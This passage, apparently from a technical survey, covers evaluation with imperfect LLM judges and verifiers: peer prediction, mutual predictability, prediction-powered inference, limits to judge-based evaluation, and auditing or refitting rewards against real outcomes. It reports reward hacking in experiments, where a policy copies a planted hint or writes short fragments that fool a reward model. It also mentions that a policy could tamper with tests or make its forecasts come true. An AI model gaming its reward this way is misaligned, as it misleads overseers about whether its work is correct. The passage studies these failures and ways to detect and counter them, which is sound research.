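Under this answer key, both graders exceed 50% on every verdict, so the printed counts do not trigger the alarm. The key also refutes the later paper's threshold of 46% for the same totals.

The method itself is sound and gives the right threshold when applied to these counts. The second grader chose A 4 times and a tie 3 times, and the first chose B 10 times. For both to be more than two-thirds correct on every verdict, the answer key could contain at most 5 As, 4 ties and 14 Bs. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs, so an alarm set at two-thirds would sound. Measured against the votes of human experts, one grader was right on 25% of the As and the other on 14% of the ties, so both did fall below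 50% on at least one verdict. The claim about the graders was therefore true on that key, but it could not be proved from their disagreements alone.

### Labels that predict one another

Alarms only rule things out, whereas a training reward has to say which answers are better. Peer prediction tries to get such a signal from how well one model's answer helps to predict another's. In a simple version, a predictor estimates the chance that a second model will answer "yes" to a question, then reads the first model's answer and estimates again. The first model's score is

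$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{second model's answer} \mid \text{first model's answer})}{P(\text{second model's answer})}$$

If the estimate rises from 50% to 80% and the second model answers "yes", the first model scores +0.68. A vague answer that leaves the estimate at 50% scores 0. Unlike a vote, the method can reward an answer for the information it contains even when the two answers differ.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on language models. In theory, the method should work only for models trained on the peer-prediction reward, but it also ranked ordinary models sensibly. Larger models received higher average scores across 85 subject areas, and scores correlated positively with accuracy at the subject-area level. The researchers also used model size as a proxy for reasoning quality, which is reasonable within one model family but indirect.

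These results make sense if most of what ordinary models have in common is true information. If the models share a misconception, the score favours the misconception over the correct answer. Suppose the second model wrongly says "yes", and the first model's correct "no" lowers the predicted chance of "yes" from 50% to 20%. The correct answer then scores −1.32, while repeating the misconception would have scored +0.68.

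Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a 2025 method, applies a similar idea to a whole set of labels. It shows a model many labelled items, such as pairs of answers marked "A is better" or "B is better", hides one label, and measures how probable the model finds that label given all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the total over all items mutual predictability. For items xₙ with labels yₙ, it is

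$$\sum_n \log_2 P\big(y_n \mid x_n,\ \text{all the other labelled items}\big)$$

ICM searches for the labels that maximise this total, without being given any. The total approximates the probability of the whole set of labels; calculating that probability exactly would require predicting each label from only the earlier ones. The hope is that a model has already learned a concept such as "correct" or "helpful", and that labels following this concept will be easy to predict from one another.

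Other concepts can be easier to predict. The table gives invented figures for 100 pairs of answers.

| What the labels follow | Probability of each hidden label | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | −100 |
| Which answer is better | 90% | −15.2 |
| Which answer is longer | 95% | −7.4 |
| Always "A is better" | 99% | −1.4 |

Selecting labels by score alone would favour the useless ones in the bottom row, much as majority voting can reward a model for giving the same answer to every problem. A developer can exclude these labels by requiring the label to change when the two answers swap places. Labels based on length pass that test and still score higher than labels based on quality. A model that judges quality consistently but wrongly would also produce labels that predict one another well, and a reward model trained on them would learn the same mistaken standard.

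## Small samples of human or real-world checks

A few human labels can reveal a mistake that all the models make, which comparing the models with each other would miss. Developers need fewer labels to measure how good a model is than to correct the reward it trains on.

### Correcting a judge's average

A developer who wants to know what share of a model's answers are right can have a judge mark 10,000 of them cheaply, but the share the judge accepts may be too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, corrects for this. People label a small random sample, and the developer uses their labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. For example, if the judge accepts 70% of the 10,000 answers, and on a separate sample of 100 it accepts 72 while people accept 66, its estimated error is 6 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 70 − 6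 = 64%.

Let s be the human verdict on an answer and s̃ the judge's verdict, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With n answers that people have labelled and N that only the judge has marked, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s - s)}{n}$$

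The judge's bias cancels, so the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. When N is large, the first part of the variance almost disappears. The judge then reduces the number of labels needed only if Var(s̃ − s) is smaller than Var(s), the variance per label without a judge.

If a judge is 90% accurate, the difference s̃ − s is 0 for 90% of answers and +1 or −1 for the rest, so its variance is about 0.10. If the evaluated model is right half the time, Var(s) is 0.25, so each label used with the judge gives as much precision as 2.5 labels alone. With 100 labels, the standard error falls from 5 percentage points to 3.2. If the model is right 90% of the time, Var(s) is 0.09. The correction then raises the variance per label to about 0.10, so the developer would do slightly better to ignore the judge.

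A tuned version avoids this loss by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. At the best weight, each human label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This factor is about 2.8 in the first example, if the judge wrongly accepts as often as it wrongly rejects, and about 1.25 in the second. A judge that accepted everything would still be 90% accurate on the second model, but its verdicts would save no labels.

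### Why the saving stops at half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the second example is typical of new models. Their theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and a random sample of human labels. It assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. No unbiased method that learns about the judge's errors only from the labelled sample can then make n labels worth more than 2n labels without the judge, however many verdicts the judge gives.

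For example, suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. Those mistakes do the least damage if they are all false rejections. The judge then accepts 80 answers, all of them right, and rejects 20, half of them right. The accepted answers have zero variance, and the rejected ones have a variance of 0.25. The average variance over all 100 answers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the model and the judge both have error rate e, this factor is 2(1 − e), which approaches 2 only as both become nearly perfect.

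An uncorrected judge is worse, because it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks 100 two-option questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A matches the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while B matches it on only 85, so the judge ranks A above B even though B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues show that in this kind of case, where the model is right wherever the judge is, even the best correction makes each label worth at most 1.125 labels used without a judge.

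A judge can agree with people on most answers and still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees on 90% of answers, it can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so its ranking is reliable only when the models are more than 20 points apart.

In experiments, using a judge usually saved fewer labels than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it more than halved the number of labels needed only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the saving, but not beyond half for models about as good as the judge or better. These models are now old, but the theorem applies to newer ones whenever its conditions hold.

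The limit is looser if the judge makes fewer errors than the model. A judge with half as many errors could in principle make each label worth up to four, and one with a tenth as many, up to twenty. Knowing the judge's error rates from another source could also help, since the theorem assumes no such knowledge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses those rates in the estimate, much as noise-corrected GRPO uses them in the reward, and allows the rates to differ between kinds of answers.

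Correcting an LLM judge for a suspected bias can make its scores less reliable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped where length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of news summaries, people also gave longer ones higher scores, and the correction made it harder to pick out the best. A developer needs some human labels to know which situation applies.

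### What an expert's answer adds

The theorem makes an exception for tasks where judging is much easier than answering. A trusted reference answer can put a task in this group, because the judge then only has to compare two answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference answer helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and experts marked 1,200 model answers to those questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

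Judges without a correct reference agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it could not. With an expert's reference, a 7-billion-parameter model could judge better than GPT-4o without one. Judges' weakness on questions they cannot answer makes the theorem's conditions more likely to hold, because a new model is most useful on the questions that older models get wrong.

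A reference has to be correct to help. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the GPT-4-written references that MT-Bench supplied for its 40 questions and found 15 incorrect or badly reasoned.

Each of the new questions took about an hour to write, answer and check. Three annotators all agreed on only 54% of the answers, even with the reference in front of them. The researchers left out the 14% with no clear majority verdict, so the judges' scores come from the clearer cases.

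### Auditing answers during training

Correcting an average is enough for measurement but not for training, because the correction may show that a judge accepts six answers too many in every hundred without identifying which ones.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a verifier's own output can't show whether it has accepted wrong answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, and they call a wrong answer that it also accepts a hack. Two training runs could be identical, including their random choices, except that every accepted answer is right in one and some are hacks in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both runs, so the policy receives the same updates and writes the same answers. The training logs are therefore identical, and no monitor that reads only the logs can tell whether there are any hacks.

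Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't help a developer find them, because the logs are consistent with many ways of dividing the accepted answers into right answers and hacks. Nor can the developer guarantee from the logs alone that an update will reduce hacks without reducing right answers. If the right answers and the hacks were swapped, the logs would be the same, but an update that would have reduced only hacks would reduce only right answers.

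This is a precise version of the trust regress, but it rules out only guarantees that hold in every possible case. Someone who knows the task can dismiss many of those cases, such as one in which "Certainly" is the right answer to a sum. A warning signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues proposed for rubrics may also be right most of the time, but measuring how often requires labels.

Hacks can also become more common because training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one right answer, one hack and one answer that the verifier rejects. The hack's share of the accepted answers grows if it starts out more likely than the right answer and shrinks if it starts out less likely. But in a language model, all answers depend on the same parameters, so learning to avoid rejected answers can favour hacks even when they start out rare.

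To counter this, Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to find out which are right. Let g be the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the verifier's reward fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of the audited hacks fastest. They add to each update the correction

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets its strength. Moving against h makes the audited hacks less likely. Removing the part of h that lies along g keeps the share of accepted answers growing at the same rate as before. If g is (1, 0) and h is (0.6, 0.8), for example, the correction is −λ(0, 0.8). Every accepted answer is either right or a hack, so whatever the correction takes from the hacks goes to the right answers.

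The audits cover only accepted answers, because the paper assumes that rejected ones are wrong, and they can cover just a random fraction of those. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of an audit, each hack found counts four times, which gives the right update direction on average. Rarer audits need larger weights and make individual updates noisier. A developer could audit suspicious answers more often and adjust the weights to match, but the guarantee doesn't extend to answers with no chance of an audit. Moya and colleagues leave open how best to choose which answers to audit.

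One experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, using a task that required replacing each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors earlier on, so copying it earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

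The contrast is striking, but the researchers planted the hint and had first trained the model on examples that included many hacks. The audits also contained no errors. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers in every round would be a lot of work for human annotators, and they couldn't stop after the first round because old audits become outdated as the policy changes. The assumption that the verifier accepts every right answer fits poorly with the maths verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, which mostly err by rejecting right answers.

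### Refitting a reward model on real outcomes

Audits become much cheaper when an observed outcome can replace the annotator's judgment. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) calls an answer "settled" when its outcome is known. Reddy and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on short Python problems. Running the tests settled each program, but three of the four training runs used rewards from a simple reward model based only on features of the code.

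Three of the four runs started with the same reward model, fitted to 1,600 programs and their test results. The first kept it frozen. The second refitted it every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the recent programs. The third did the same but used a language model's estimates instead of test results. The fourth run used the test results directly as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Average reward at the end | Average test score at the end | Best test score during training |
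|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen model, the policy eventually wrote fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but rarely worked. Refitting on test results reached 86% of the fourth run's final test score with about a tenth as many test executions. Refitting on the language model's estimates also helped, but those estimates differed from the true test score by 0.32 on average.

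The table reports one run of each kind, so the gap between 0.288 and 0.397 could partly be luck. Test scores fell from their best even in the run that trained on the tests themselves, so reward hacking can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. The collapse with the frozen model is far larger and fits the earlier experiments.

Reddy and Karmakar had also hoped that the reward model's error on settled programs would rise whenever hacking got worse, so that a developer could run more tests at those moments. Before the experiment, they set a target correlation of at least 0.5 between the two, but they found 0.06. The refits repaired the reward but didn't show when it most needed repair, so a developer could not have used them to tell when it was safe to run fewer tests.

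Correcting the judge's scores on average didn't work either. In a separate test, the researchers replaced each of a judge's scores with the average test result of the programs that received it. This cut the typical error by about 30%, but such a correction preserves the order of the scores, so the judge still ranks the same programs first. Because the judge scored most programs too low, the correction also raised scores generally, and the most overrated programs went from being overrated by an average of 0.52 to 0.76.

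Evidence is mixed on which programs to test. In artificial programming tasks, 300 tests on the programs the reward model ranked highest improved the model more than 3,000 tests on random programs did. This makes sense because training rewards the top-ranked programs, so mistakes there do the most harm. But with real Python code, testing the top-ranked programs was no better than testing random ones. Reddy and Karmakar ruled out two explanations but still don't know why.

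Targeted checks also can't replace the random sample that prediction-powered inference needs. A developer who checks only top-ranked answers will usually overestimate how overrated the whole set is. Moya and colleagues record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, which lets the same checks serve both purposes.

### Which preferences have an outcome

Code is an easy case because its tests run in seconds. Reddy and Karmakar also suggest robotics and automated biology laboratories, where results don't depend on anyone's opinion. For slower questions, they propose training a model on material up to some date and scoring its predictions against what happened next. This avoids the wait, provided the training data contains nothing from after that date.

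Most requests that need preference labels are harder to settle, as some invented examples show.

| Request | What could settle it | Likely wait | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make this program faster | A timed run | Seconds | Whether people can still maintain the code |
| Will this bill pass by June? | The vote | Months | Whether a 70% forecast was reasonable |
| Will this finding replicate? | A repeat of the study | Years | Whether the repeat was done well |
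| Should I take this job? | How the job turns out | Years | What would have happened otherwise |
| Which goldfish poem is better? | Only readers' opinions | None | Whose opinion counts |

Forecasts need a scoring rule that rewards an honest probability. One such rule gives a penalty of (y − p)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. This kind of reward fits Liang and colleagues' argument from predictive coding better than Dual RM does, because it checks the model's explicit prediction against an event outside the system.

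The repair regress returns when outcomes take a long time to observe. If an outcome takes six months and the developer trains a new policy every month, each label applies to a policy six versions old. A reward model can score the newest answers while their outcomes are pending, but nothing checks those scores until the outcomes arrive.

Outcomes also need someone or something to record them. Reddy and Karmakar accept that their method moves trust to the tests, the measuring equipment and the rules for choosing what to settle. A policy could try to tamper with any of these, or pick only easy predictions. It could also act to make its own forecasts come true, which they call an open safety problem.

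Waiting won't help with the poems. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) points out that when raters disagree for good reasons, there may be no single correct label. Combining their ratings into a single label anyway can lead a developer to choose a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one a better method would select. The share of readers who prefer the first poem does have a correct value, and a developer can estimate it from a small random sample of readers, with or without a judge's help.
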